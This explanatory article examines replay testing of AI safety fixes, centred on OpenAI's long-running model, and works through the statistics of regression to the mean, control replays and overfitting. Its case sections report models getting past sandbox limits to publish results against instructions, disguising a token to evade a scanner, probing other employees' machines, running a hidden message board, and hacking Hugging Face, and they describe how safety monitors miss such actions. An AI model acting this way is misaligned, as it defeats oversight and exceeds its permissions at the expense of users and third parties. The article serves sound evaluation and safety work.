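# Testing AI safety fixes by replaying known failures

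## What a replay test is, and the case that raised the question

A replay test runs a system again in a situation where it failed before. After a repair, engineers in many fields recreate the conditions of the fault to see whether it returns. AI developers do the same when a model misbehaves. They retrain the model, change its instructions or add a safeguard, then test it again in the scenario where it failed. If it now behaves well, the fix seems to have worked, but the strength of that conclusion depends on how the developers chose the scenarios and what they used to build the fix.

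Suppose a delivery company's route planner has three times sent a tall van towards a bridge too low for it. The programmers mark the three roads as closed to tall vans. This is a *fix*, meaning any change they make to stop a failure. Then they ask the planner for the same three trips again, which is a *replay*. If they keep those trips on file and rerun them after every later update, in case an update reopens the roads, each trip serves as a *regression test*. The three trips are also the *development cases*, the scenarios the programmers used to build, tune or choose the fix. All of them belong to one *failure bucket*, a defined class of scenarios that share the features that seem to matter to the failure. Here, the shared feature is a vehicle taller than something on its shortest route. Any trip in that bucket that had no influence on the fix is a *held-out scenario*.

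Suppose the delivery area has forty low bridges. The planner passes all three replayed trips but would still route a van that is too tall under any of the other 37. This is *overfitting*, where success on the development cases does not carry over to other scenarios of the same kind. A better fix would compare the van's height with every clearance on the map. Both fixes would pass the replay of the three old trips, but a single trip under a fourth bridge would tell them apart.

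The route planner always gives the same answer to the same request. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding assistants, can give different answers because it samples its output, picking each piece of text partly at random. If the model also works on live computers, testers may be unable to put everything back as it was. A replay that can vary between runs for either reason is called a *stochastic replay*. A single run without the failure shows only that the failure did not happen that time.

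### Two uses of a replay

Developers may use a replay to check that a known failure has not returned, or to estimate how well the fix generalizes to tasks where nobody has seen a failure yet.

Let *f(s)* be the probability that the fixed system fails in scenario *s*. A regression check concerns *f(s)* for the scenarios already on file. The general question concerns the average of *f(s)* over the whole failure bucket, with each scenario weighted by how often it comes up in real use. Replaying ten known scenarios estimates the average over those ten. The result can also serve as an estimate for the whole bucket if the ten are a fair sample of it and the developers built the fix without using them.

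Both conditions are hard to meet. The scenarios are on file because the system failed in them, so they are an unusual sample. Known failures are also the obvious material to use when building a fix.

A bad result is less ambiguous than a good one. If the system fails again in an old scenario, the fix has not eliminated the failure from the bucket that scenario belongs to.

### OpenAI's long-running model

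OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on July 20, 2026, describes the case that brought the question into public view. The company had built a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods. In May, it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Employees were using the model on a limited scale, under monitoring, when it began to do things that OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured.

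The trouble arose because this model often kept trying when it ran into the limits of its sandbox, the closed-off computing environment in which it worked. Earlier models would stop and return to the user. In one internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to an internal Slack channel, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit results publicly on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour getting past the restrictions on outside access before submitting its results. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other participants had already read it, and six later record entries cited it. In another case, the model tried to recover solutions that other systems had submitted privately,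 and it worked around a check that had blocked its first attempt. Each step could look acceptable when a safeguard checked it alone.

Yoav Hollander, who spent several decades verifying computer chips and self-driving cars, examined OpenAI's published tests to find out why the evaluations had missed this, and reported his findings on the Foretellix blog (2026). OpenAI's Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, has two rules that cover the speedrun case. An explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks text found inside a task, and a model in doubt should ask before it takes a costly or irreversible step. OpenAI has also published test prompts for the Spec. Hollander counted 47 for the general clause on whose instructions come first, but none for the clause on authority that a user hands over implicitly or the clauses on confirming before an irreversible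 action. His count covers only the public tests. OpenAI says it uses internal tests to measure the behaviour of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, but by its own account those tests did not catch the failures either.

OpenAI paused access to the model and made four changes. It used the observed failures to write new adversarial evaluations. It also retrained the model. The one example it gives is training the model to remember instructions over long runs, after it found that its models did this worse as runs grew longer. It built a separate monitor that reviews the whole course of the model's work for signs that the model is bypassing a constraint, and can pause the session and alert the user. It also gave users better ways to inspect long sessions.

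OpenAI then tested the monitoring system by rerunning "a small set" of internal deployment environments in which the model had earlier pursued misaligned actions, meaning actions that went against what its users or developers wanted. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before. They missed some, all of which OpenAI judged to be of low severity. In one miss, the model launched a tool with fewer restrictions than the job needed. In another, it explored computers it had no good reason to enter and tried unsuccessfully to reach some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have shut down every process within its reach, but the command timed out. The timeout prevented any harm, and it had more to do with the computer that day than with the model or the monitor. OpenAI concluded that it could restore limited internal access, and did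 so.

In a footnote to the report, OpenAI explains that the reruns may not produce the same misaligned action each time, because of randomness and because it could not reconstruct the environments perfectly. This makes the replay stochastic, so several missing details matter more. OpenAI did not publish the number of environments, the number of runs in each, or any rates. It did not describe a control replay, in which the old system goes through the same reconstructed environments to show how often it would misbehave there. It also did not disclose whether the replayed incidents were the ones it had used to tune the safeguards.

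Without rates, "considerably more" could describe a monitor that improved or one that didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old safeguards caught three misaligned actions out of ten. If the new ones caught nine out of ten, the monitor is three times as good. If they caught nine out of thirty, because the model happened to misbehave more often in the reruns, the monitor is no better. The number of false alarms is also missing, and it matters because a monitor that paused every session would catch every misaligned action. OpenAI describes the first version of its safeguards as deliberately conservative and says it has gone on tuning them to reduce needless interruptions. The system now in use therefore differs somewhat from the one tested in the replay, which is why each adjustment calls for a regression test.

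The result also measures whether misaligned actions are caught, not how often the model attempts them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, praised OpenAI for the pause and its candour, but this was his main complaint. He had hoped to read that the model now rarely tried such things. He doubted that forgotten instructions were the root of the problem, and he warned that patching "the marginal issue over and over" leaves the underlying tendency in place for more capable models.

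### The case for OpenAI's procedure

OpenAI holds that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, because test conditions never quite match real use. It therefore thinks a developer should give a new model to a few people, watch it closely, keep the ability to pause it, and turn whatever goes wrong into new tests. On this view, the replay was a last check before the larger test, which was another round of monitored use. The replay therefore did not have to be a good estimate of how the model behaves in general.

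Two of OpenAI's observations support this. The company found that improvement on the evaluations it had built from incidents led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. This bears directly on overfitting, because the tasks employees brought to the model afterwards cannot have been development cases. OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since access resumed. The decision was only to allow limited access inside the company, under a monitor that could stop a session, so a mistaken estimate would do less harm than in a public release. OpenAI has since widened its monitoring, and said in November that it now covers all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

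The general method also has outside support. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described the same cycle to the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in which developers evaluate a model, notice bad behaviour, trace it to particular training environments, change the training data and move on. He considers this workable for current systems but expects it to stop working once models are highly aware of their situation and do work that people cannot follow. He thought it plausible that this would begin soon, but was not sure.

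The two observations are harder to evaluate because OpenAI published no figures for either. "Safer" could reflect the retraining, the monitor or a change in what employees asked the model to do. Serious circumvention could also have gone undetected, since much of the detection depends on the monitor whose quality is in question. Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), a follow-up from August, gives a reason to take that possibility seriously at OpenAI in particular. In it, Hollander recounts that AI agents at the company had run a covert message board inside an internal software repository since early May. OpenAI wiped the board in July without knowing it was there, and the agents rebuilt it within days. Hollander thinks the board went unnoticed because OpenAI had no check that would have found it, not because an existing check was too lenient.

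A better-known incident, which OpenAI disclosed a day after the July report, did not test the new safeguards. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that went on for several days and that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. The break-in is evidence of what such models will try, but they were "operating under reduced safeguards", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, notes that the new safeguards were off for that test and that the two reports may concern different models.

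### "Validated on its own training set"

In his July post for Foretellix, Hollander objects that the reruns are random in their details but "still anchored to the known incidents". Randomness changes what the model does without putting it in a new environment. He would define the failure bucket first and then test across it. In the speedrun case, the bucket contains any task in which someone in charge forbids a hard-to-undo step that the task's own documents call for. His example of another member is a model told to prepare a software release without publishing it, while the project's release guide ends with the command to publish. That scenario doesn't mention NanoGPT, and a fix that had really taught the model whose instructions come first should work there too.

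His own procedure would record results for each bucket in a coverage map, generate training data where the model does badly, and then confirm the improvement on randomised scenarios that come from the same buckets but were not used in training, so that the fix "isn't validated on its own training set". In August he added that AI companies already find failures, retrain and test again. He also wants each failure to lead to new kinds of test, rather than only a fix for that one case. He acknowledges that he reasons by analogy from chips and cars, and that the method does not deal with a model that sets out to defeat the testing. He has no data showing that OpenAI's safeguards would have done worse on fresh scenarios.

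Hollander's phrase about the training set described his own procedure, not OpenAI's. It would be literally true of the July replay only if the replayed incidents were among the cases used to develop whatever the replay was testing. For the retrained model, this would mean that OpenAI made training data from those incidents or picked among versions of the model by their scores on them. For the monitor, it would mean that engineers adjusted its instructions or alarm threshold until it caught those same runs, or chose its design because it caught them. This would hold even if the monitor was never trained in the technical sense, because tuning by hand against a list of cases has the same effect.

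If OpenAI instead built the fix from some incidents and replayed others it had kept aside, the phrase is false. A weaker worry would remain, because all the incidents came from one model, at one company, during one period of limited use, and they may resemble each other far more than they resemble what the model will encounter next. In that case, success on the reserved incidents would still be evidence, but only about a narrow part of the bucket.

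OpenAI's account leaves both possibilities open. The company drew both its evaluations and its replay environments from observed failures, so some overlap is likely unless it deliberately avoided it. But the training it describes aims at a general ability to remember instructions, and a monitor that reviews an entire course of work is a broad remedy, not one designed for a single incident. A list of the incidents used to develop the fix would settle the question. Even if the overlap were complete, the replay would still be a useful check on the known failures, but it would not show how often the safeguards miss new ones.

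Hollander reports in the Foretellix post that Greenblatt had asked for information such as how often the misbehaviour occurs on similar tasks. To measure that rate, someone has to decide which tasks count as similar, run a known number of them, and count the attempts that the monitor missed as well as those it caught, which takes a judge independent of the monitor. This would also separate how often the model attempts the misbehaviour from how often the safeguards stop it, which OpenAI's summary combines.

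Even a low rate of bad behaviour would not be enough by itself, because the remaining instances could be more severe. Greenblatt told Patel that since early 2025 he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst instances became more extreme. He said this had roughly happened until a recent rise in frequency, which he had not foreseen. He would expect falling rates and rising severity when developers work hard to reduce the problems they can detect. OpenAI's replay result included a judgement of severity but no rate, and it covered environments where the worst behaviour had already occurred once.

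## Why a failure may vanish on replay without a working fix

A system that fails only some of the time can pass a replay by luck, and this is more likely because developers choose scenarios in which they saw the system fail. Some of these scenarios produce the failure nearly every time, but others rarely do and were chosen only because the run somebody looked at happened to be a bad one. The system usually passes when these are replayed, even without a fix. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*, because cases picked for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one on the next measurement.

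Highway engineers have long had to allow for improvement that would have happened without a fix, because they usually choose sites for safety work by their high accident counts. The US Federal Highway Administration warns that accidents at such a site would probably fall in the next period even if nobody touched the road. Elvik (1997) criticised simple before-and-after studies of accident blackspots for the same reason. Programmers have the same problem with *flaky tests*, which sometimes pass and sometimes fail on identical code. *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests* (Lam, Muslu and colleagues) describes developers who thought they had fixed such tests by increasing time values in them. In the study's experiments, the new values made no difference to how often the tests failed.

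### How large the effect can be

Let *p* be the probability that the unfixed system fails in a given scenario on a single run. Suppose the system runs once in each of many scenarios and the developers keep those where it failed. A scenario with *p* = 0.5 is five times as likely to enter the set as one with *p* = 0.1. The set therefore contains each kind of scenario in proportion to its *p*, and the unfixed system's expected failure rate on replay is

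E[*p*²] / E[*p*],

where E[ ] stands for the average over all the scenarios, including those where the system passed. The same quantity equals E[*p*] + Var(*p*)/E[*p*], where Var(*p*) is the variance of the failure rates, a measure of how much they differ between scenarios. If every scenario fails 10% of the time, there is no variance, and the replayed failures recur only 10% of the time. If one scenario in ten always fails and the others never do, every replayed failure recurs.

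Most real sets will lie somewhere between. Suppose *p* follows a Beta(1,9) distribution, a standard curve for probabilities, in which most scenarios seldom fail and a few fail often. The average rate E[*p*] is 1/10 and E[*p*²] is 2/110, so the expected failure rate when the unchanged system is replayed is E[*p*²]/E[*p*] = 2/11, or 18%. Every selected scenario failed when the developers recorded it, so a team that compared the two rates would credit a fix that did nothing with removing 82% of the failures.

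Of 1,000 scenarios, about 100 fail on the first run. On the second, about 18 of those fail again, and about 82 of the 900 that had passed now fail. The total is still about 100, but anyone who reran only the original failures would see about 82 of them pass and would miss the 82 or so new failures.

Requiring a scenario to fail repeatedly before it enters the set raises the chance that it will fail again, but only gradually. In this example, a scenario that failed twice in two runs has a 25% chance of failing on the next, and it takes eight failures in a row to raise that to 50%. If ten scenarios each failed once, the unfixed system has a 13% chance of passing all ten when the developers replay each one once.

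Some real failures are much more persistent than this. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, collected 536 failures from systems of several language-model agents working together on web tasks, then reran the tasks without changing anything. The same failure came back in 68% of the reruns, and in 41% of the cases it came back all three times. Most of the other reruns failed differently, and only 6.9% of the cases produced an accepted answer within three tries. The systems had failed 536 of their 600 first attempts, so regression towards their average would rarely produce a success. Even an accepted answer could be misleading. One rerun still lacked the data whose absence had caused the original failure, but it gave the right figure for snowy New Year's Eves in Chicago by relying on general weather patterns.

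A small coding agent in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) was more consistent still. It tried each of 128 tasks eight times, never solving 83 of them and solving 10 every time. By those counts, four-fifths of its failed runs came from tasks it never solved, where a second try would have made little difference. Regression to the mean is small when a system cannot do a task. Replays of safety failures are more likely to involve occasional lapses by a system that usually behaves well, and for these the regression is large.

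Zhang and Long (2026) measured this effect in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* They reanalysed 7,554 runs from a benchmark that compares coding agents with and without *skills*, folders of instructions that an agent can load for a task. Each agent had at most three runs per task in each condition. Where agents had passed at least 80% of their runs without skills, loading the skills appeared to lower the pass rate by 16.1 percentage points. On runs not used to select these cases, the drop was 0.5 points, indistinguishable from zero. When Zhang and Long selected cases where skills seemed to hurt, the drop was 56.2 points on the runs used for selection and 9.9 on the others, so luck explained most of the apparent harm but perhaps not all.

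Zhang and Long also tried a rule that withheld skills wherever an agent had already done well without them. Scored on the recorded runs, the rule seemed to raise the pass rate by 2.9 points. They then shuffled the labels that marked which runs had used skills, which removed any real effect, and the rule still seemed to raise the pass rate by 4.5 points. On runs that hadn't been used to decide where to withhold skills, the gain was 0.1 points. The apparent gains were inflated because the same lucky runs were used both to choose the cases and to score the rule.

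### The same effect in monitors

A new monitor can look much better than the old one if developers test it on what the old one missed. Suppose a model takes 1,000 bad actions. Each monitor catches 80% of them, and their errors are independent, so the new monitor is as likely to catch an action the old one missed as any other.

| | New monitor catches | New monitor misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
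| Old monitor caught | 640 | 160 | 800 |
| Old monitor missed | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Suppose a new monitor catches 160 of the 200 actions that the old one missed. The catch rate on these known failures rises from zero to 80%. But the new monitor also misses 160 actions that the old one caught, so it catches no more actions overall. If the old monitor is a language model with sampled output, rerunning it on the actions it missed would catch some of them, so the catch rate might rise even without a new monitor.

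Real monitors usually share some blind spots, so the new one would probably catch fewer than 160 of the old misses. It would then also miss fewer than 160 of the old catches, because the gains and losses must cancel if both monitors catch 800 in total. The bias reverses if developers learned of the incidents only because the old monitor raised an alarm. The old monitor then has a perfect record on that set, and an equally good replacement looks worse.

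When developers rerun the model as well as the monitor, the model may not attempt the bad action again, as OpenAI acknowledged of its own replay. Developers must therefore count the attempts in the replay itself and calculate the catch rate as the share of those attempts that the monitor caught. Suppose they replay 50 incidents, the model attempts the bad action in ten, and the monitor catches eight. The monitor missed two of ten attempts, a miss rate of 20%. Dividing the two misses by all 50 replays would understate the miss rate at 4%, because 40 of those replays would have ended without a bad action even with the monitor switched off.

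Developers can avoid this problem by giving both monitors the same recorded transcripts. The transcripts contain every bad action, so developers can compare the two monitors action by action. They still need live runs to learn what the model does after a monitor stops it.

### Control replays and paired comparison

Developers can separate the effect of a fix from luck by also replaying the unfixed system, under the same conditions and the same number of times as the fixed one. Regression to the mean then affects both systems equally. Medical researchers use a placebo group for the same reason. People tend to seek treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, as *The need to control for regression to the mean in social psychology* explains, so many would feel better soon afterwards even on an inert pill.

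Luan and colleagues used plain reruns as a control for two common repair methods. Within three tries, asking the system to reflect on its failed answer repaired 4.3% of the failures, and giving it comments from a separate critic repaired 3.7%. Rerunning the system without any advice repaired 6.9%. Without this control, either method might have looked like a modest success.

A control also exposes differences in the environment. In one of Luan and colleagues' replays, Wikipedia's server rejected a request that it had answered in the original run. A fixed system tested only later would have faced a different problem from the one the old system failed. In *Contain, Conform, Compare*, the unchanged agent ran in the same job queue as every modified version, so a temporary equipment fault had a similar chance of affecting each.

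*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested whether a model could find the decisive mistake in another agent's failed run and correct it with a single action. The agents issued refunds, cancelled orders and adjusted stock in a simulated back office for an online shop. The simulation is deterministic, so Canale and Soulis could restore its exact state before any step, and they checked that every recorded observation came back identical. They replaced the agent's action with the proposed one, then let the same agent continue by itself five times. For the control, called the *paired placebo*, they returned to the same step, replayed the agent's original action and again let it continue five times. A correction's score is the success rate after the new action minus the success rate after the original one.

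Canale and Soulis kept a failure only if the agent failed the task in at least two of three separate attempts, and then at least four times out of five when restarted just before its first irreversible action. Of 78 candidates, 62 qualified, with an average success rate of 3.5% in that last check. Yet when Canale and Soulis restarted the same 62 runs from a random step and changed nothing, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. Subtracting the placebo result left −0.6 points, close to the zero expected when nothing changes. With corrections suggested by Grok 4.7, the best of the 13 models tested, the agents succeeded 55.8% of the time, for a net gain of 51.3 points.

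The difference between 3.5% and 27.7% shows how much recovery depends on where a replay starts, so the placebo has to start at the same step as the fix. In one failed run, the agent had not sent a customer the required email. It never succeeded in five tries when restarted with its original action at step 34, but it succeeded three times from step 42 and once from step 43. Gemini 3.8 Flash proposed a different refund at step 42, and the agent then failed all five times. Without the placebo, that correction would look merely useless, but it reduced the successes from three out of five to none. Accounting for the placebo also reversed the order of two models. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a slightly higher raw success rate than Gemini 4 Argon, at 53.2% against 52.3%, but a lower net score, at 42.3 points against 48.4, though the benchmark was too small to establish which was better.

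The selection rules could not remove luck when the agent was good. In a side experiment by Canale and Soulis, Qwen 3.8 Flash passed 92% of its tasks. Only three failures in 210 first attempts met the two-out-of-three rule, and when they restarted those runs without any correction, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time. These are only three cases from one simulated environment, but they fit the formula. If failure rates follow a Beta(1,99) distribution, which has a mean of 1%, an unfixed system repeats only about 2% of its recorded failures.

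Running both systems in the same scenarios also lets developers compare them scenario by scenario. Some scenarios are hard for both systems, and taking the difference within each scenario cancels much of that shared difficulty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this whenever two models answer the same questions. If their scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5 across questions, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. Clinical researchers sometimes similarly give each patient both the treatment and the control, but *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* notes that this is hard when a treatment has lasting effects. Developers who can restore an environment exactly avoid this problem.

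### Cases that used to pass

Even a well-controlled replay of old failures measures a particular kind of improvement. Let *q* be the fixed system's failure rate in a scenario where the unfixed system's rate was *p*. The expected difference between the control replay and the replay of the fixed system is

E[*p*(*p* − *q*)] / E[*p*].

This is the average improvement, with each scenario weighted by how often it used to fail. A scenario that never failed has a weight of zero, so a fix could ruin it without affecting the result. To find such damage, developers must also replay cases that used to pass and check each change individually.

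Huo, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *One Verdict Is Not Enough*, show how much individual test results can change while the total stays stable. In each of their 506 tests, Meta's V-JEPA 2 model had to pick which of two videos showed a physically possible event rather than an impossible one. They ran each test under four settings that varied how much of the video the model used, and classified the test by how many of the four answers were right. They revised only the software that ran and scored the tests, and kept the model and videos unchanged. With the same software, each setting gave the same answer every time, so chance did not cause any of the changes.

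One revision corrected a bug that had averaged blank padding into the scores. Accuracy by majority vote rose from 48.3% to 48.5%. Six tests moved to a better class and five to a worse one, and three of those five went from right under every setting to wrong under every setting. Another revision changed how the software used earlier parts of each video. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, to 51.1%, even though more tests moved to a worse class (114) than to a better one (100).

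In that second revision, the number of tests with a correct majority answer fell from 228 to 226, but accuracy rose because here too the denominator changed. Huo and colleagues calculated accuracy only over tests with a clear majority, and the number of those fell from 470 to 442. A check for tests whose majority answer changed from right to wrong would also have missed 43 of the 114 that got worse, because their majority answer stayed the same. Neither revision was a safety fix, but developers who look only at the total after retraining a model could also overlook that some tests got worse while others improved.

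Comparing cases takes more care when a system's outputs are random, because old successes also regress to the mean. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each without changing anything. At least one repeat failed for 39 of the runs, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed in total. A team that had just installed a fix might have blamed it for those failures. Replaying old successes therefore also requires a control, with several runs of the system both with and without the fix.

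Regression to the mean doesn't explain every change between model versions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions of language models. Low scores on questions mostly rose and high scores mostly fell, as regression would predict. But Llama's newer version did worse in physics than its older one, while Qwen's did better, and regression alone doesn't explain why the two differed by subject.

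### Many runs in few scenarios

Repeating each replay many times gives a precise failure rate for that scenario. It does much less to show how the system behaves in other scenarios of the same kind. If developers draw *k* scenarios at random from a failure bucket and run each one *n* times, the variance of the average failure rate is

Var(*p*)/*k* + E[*p*(1 − *p*)]/(*kn*).

The second term comes from chance differences between runs of the same scenario, and more runs shrink it. The first depends on which scenarios the developers happened to draw, so only more scenarios can shrink it. Miller set out this split for language-model evaluations. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, apply it to agents that attempt the same tasks repeatedly.

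Selecting scenarios that failed once turns the Beta(1,9) example into a Beta(2,9) distribution for *p*. The average failure rate is then 18%, Var(*p*) is 0.0124 and E[*p*(1 − *p*)] is 0.136. An average over ten scenarios with 100 runs each has a variance of 0.00138, while a single run in a newly drawn scenario has a variance of 0.149. The ratio is about 108, so the 1,000 runs contain as much information about the bucket as 108 scenarios run once each. Treating them as 1,000 independent tests would give a margin of error of about ±2.4 percentage points, when the correct figure is about ±7.3.

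The first few runs of each scenario are the most useful. Running each of the ten scenarios ten times gives as much information as running 57 independent scenarios once each. Increasing that to 100 runs each does not quite double the total, and even unlimited runs would raise it only to 120. Spreading 1,000 runs over 100 scenarios, with ten runs each, would be worth 571. These figures depend on the *intraclass correlation*, which *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between tasks. Here that share is only one-twelfth, yet repeated runs of the same scenarios soon add little.

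Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 attempts at each. The standard error, which is the typical size of the sampling error, was 0.025 when they treated all 400 attempts as separate tasks and 0.073 when they grouped the attempts by task. Miller found a similar gap in real evaluations where questions come in related groups, or *clusters*. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the standard error was three times as large once he allowed for the clusters. Replay scenarios can also form clusters, for example when several incidents come from one long session or one code repository. *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, handles the calculations for both clusters and paired comparisons.

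This limit matters only when developers want to generalise. If they care only about the ten scenarios on file, as in a regression test, the first term drops out and all 1,000 runs make the estimate more precise. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can make the estimate for a fixed set of tasks arbitrarily precise, but cannot correct a set that represents real use badly.

Agents' results can still vary between runs when the model's *temperature*, which controls how much its output varies, is set to zero. Luan and colleagues ran all their systems at zero and still saw outcomes change, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports standard deviations above 1.5 percentage points between single-run scores at that setting. Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero unless the model will run that way in practice, because it changes the behaviour under test. In one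 of his examples, it also triples the smallest variance that testers can reach by repeating questions.

### When a replay produces no failures

If the fixed system passes every replay, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the tests had proved that the system can never fail. The *rule of three* gives a more sensible upper limit on the failure rate. A system with failure rate *p* passes *N* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*N*, the upper 95% confidence bound. After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

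For a claim about a whole failure bucket, *N* has to count independently drawn scenarios, not runs. If a system passes 100 runs in each of ten scenarios, *N* is 10. The exact calculation, which is better than the rule for so small an *N*, gives an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate, whereas counting runs would give 0.3%. A system that fails every time in a quarter of the bucket's scenarios would still have about a 6% chance of avoiding all of those in a draw of ten. The developers could justify a lower bound only by assuming something about how much scenarios differ, which they can't check from a record with no failures. The 1,000 runs do show that the system rarely fails in those ten scenarios.

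The bound also applies only to the kind of scenario that the developers sampled. If they drew from old incidents, it covers only incidents like those, and if they also tuned the fix on those incidents, overfitting makes the bound unreliable even there. Clean replays are evidence that the fix works only if the unfixed system would have been unlikely to do as well. In the Beta(1,9) example, the unfixed system fails in 18% of replays, so the developers would need 15 different scenarios, each run once without a failure, to bring the chance of the unfixed system doing as well below 5%.

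For a monitor, *N* is the number of bad actions the model attempted in separate scenarios. If developers replay 50 incidents, the model attempts a bad action in ten, and the monitor catches all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26%, not the 6% they would get by dividing three by 50.

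## How a fix can overfit, and what random replays leave untested

Even if control replays have ruled out luck and the fix does lower the failure rate in the replayed scenarios, it may do little in the rest of the failure bucket, because the developers may have fitted it to details of the incidents that didn't cause the failures.

### How incidents shape a fix

A fix can overfit most directly through training data. Developers can take the transcript of a failure, write the response that the model should have given, and train on the corrected version. In the speedrun case, where the model published its results on GitHub against instructions, this might teach the model to put its user's instructions above a benchmark's, or only not to post to GitHub during a speedrun, because both lessons fit the training example equally well.

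The wording of a prompt can be too narrow in the same way. An added instruction never to submit code to a public repository would prevent the speedrun incident, but it would not stop the model from publishing a software package through another service. A patch to a safeguard can also be too narrow. In another OpenAI incident, a scanner blocked the model because it detected an authentication token, a string that works like a password. The model split the token into two pieces, disguised them, and put them back together when the program ran. Engineers could teach the scanner to recognise that trick, and the updated scanner would pass a replay, but it might miss a token hidden another way. OpenAI instead built its monitor of whole sessions.

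Tuning an alarm threshold also fits a monitor to known cases. Suppose a monitor gives each session a suspicion score, and engineers set the threshold just low enough to catch all ten known incidents. Replaying those incidents then produces no misses. But if the next incident comes from the same source, it is as likely as any of the ten to have the lowest score of the eleven, so the monitor has a 1 in 11 chance of missing it, or about 9%.

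Developers can fit a fix to incidents even if they never read them or trained on them. If they build 20 versions and keep the one that does best on the incidents, the incidents have influenced which version they chose.

### The generalisation gap

The *generalisation gap* is the fixed system's failure rate across the whole bucket minus its failure rate on the development cases. With *f(s)* again standing for the probability that the fixed system fails in scenario *s*, the gap is

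E[*f(s)*] over the bucket − average *f(s)* over the development cases.

In the threshold example, the gap in the monitor's miss rate is about nine percentage points.

The gap can be much larger when a fix depends on a surface feature of the incident. Suppose a system fails in 20% of the scenarios in a bucket. Developers install a fix that cuts the failure rate to 1%, but only in the 5% of scenarios that share a surface feature with the original incident, such as a mention of GitHub.

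| Scenarios | Share of bucket | Failure rate before fix | Failure rate after fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the surface feature | 5% | 20% | 1% |
| Without it | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Whole bucket | 100% | 20% | 19.05% |

A thousand replays of the incident would produce about ten failures, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. Replaying the unfixed system as a control would not expose the problem, because it would fail about 200 times in 1,000 and the comparison would correctly show a twentyfold improvement in the replayed scenarios. But those scenarios make up only 5% of the bucket, and the other 95% still fail 20% of the time. The bucket's true failure rate is therefore 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 20%, or 19.05%, which is 18.05 points above the 1% rate in the replays.

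If the developers instead drew 200 scenarios at random from the bucket and ran each once, they would expect about 38 failures, compared with about two if the fix worked everywhere. Chance could easily put the count anywhere between 27 and 49, so the developers couldn't tell whether the fix had helped slightly or not at all, but they could tell that the failure rate was still far above 1%.

A small gap doesn't always mean the fix has generalized, because known incidents are often harder than the rest of the bucket. Suppose the unfixed system fails 60% of the time on the incidents and 20% across the bucket, and the fix brings both rates to 19%. The gap is zero, but the failure rate fell by 41 points on the incidents and only 1 point across the bucket. Developers therefore also need the unfixed system's failure rates on both.

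### Three sources of randomness

Replays such as OpenAI's vary because the model samples its output and because testers can't restore the environment exactly. Testers can also change the scenario by giving the model a different project, instruction, and irreversible step.

Replays that vary only through sampling and imperfect restoration usually stay close to the incident. In the worked example, all 1,000 replays would still mention GitHub, even if the model's wording or a server's response time changed. Such replays measure how reliably the fix works near the incident. This is useful because a fix that depended on one exact command would soon fail. A restoration error may occasionally change something important, but testers don't choose these errors and can't tell how much of the bucket they cover.

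Testers can change the scenario to check whether the fix works without the surface feature. This tests generalisation only if the new scenarios weren't used to build the fix. If developers train the model on 500 variations of an incident, rerunning those 500 still measures performance only on cases used in training.

### What added randomness missed in maze-playing agents

Researchers ran into this problem years ago when training game-playing agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. They often tested agents on the same games used in training, and added randomness so that an agent could not succeed by repeating a memorised sequence of moves. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) recommended *sticky actions*, in which the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of the one it just chose. Other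 researchers started the agent from a random position.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether such randomness prevents overfitting or reveals it. Their agents moved through mazes, collecting objects that earned rewards and avoiding others that carried penalties. The highest possible score in any maze was 2.1. They trained agents on between 10 and 10,000 mazes, then tested them on new mazes from the same generator. These are the average scores of the three best agents of one design, on the simplest kind of maze:

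| Training mazes | Score in training mazes | Score in new mazes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

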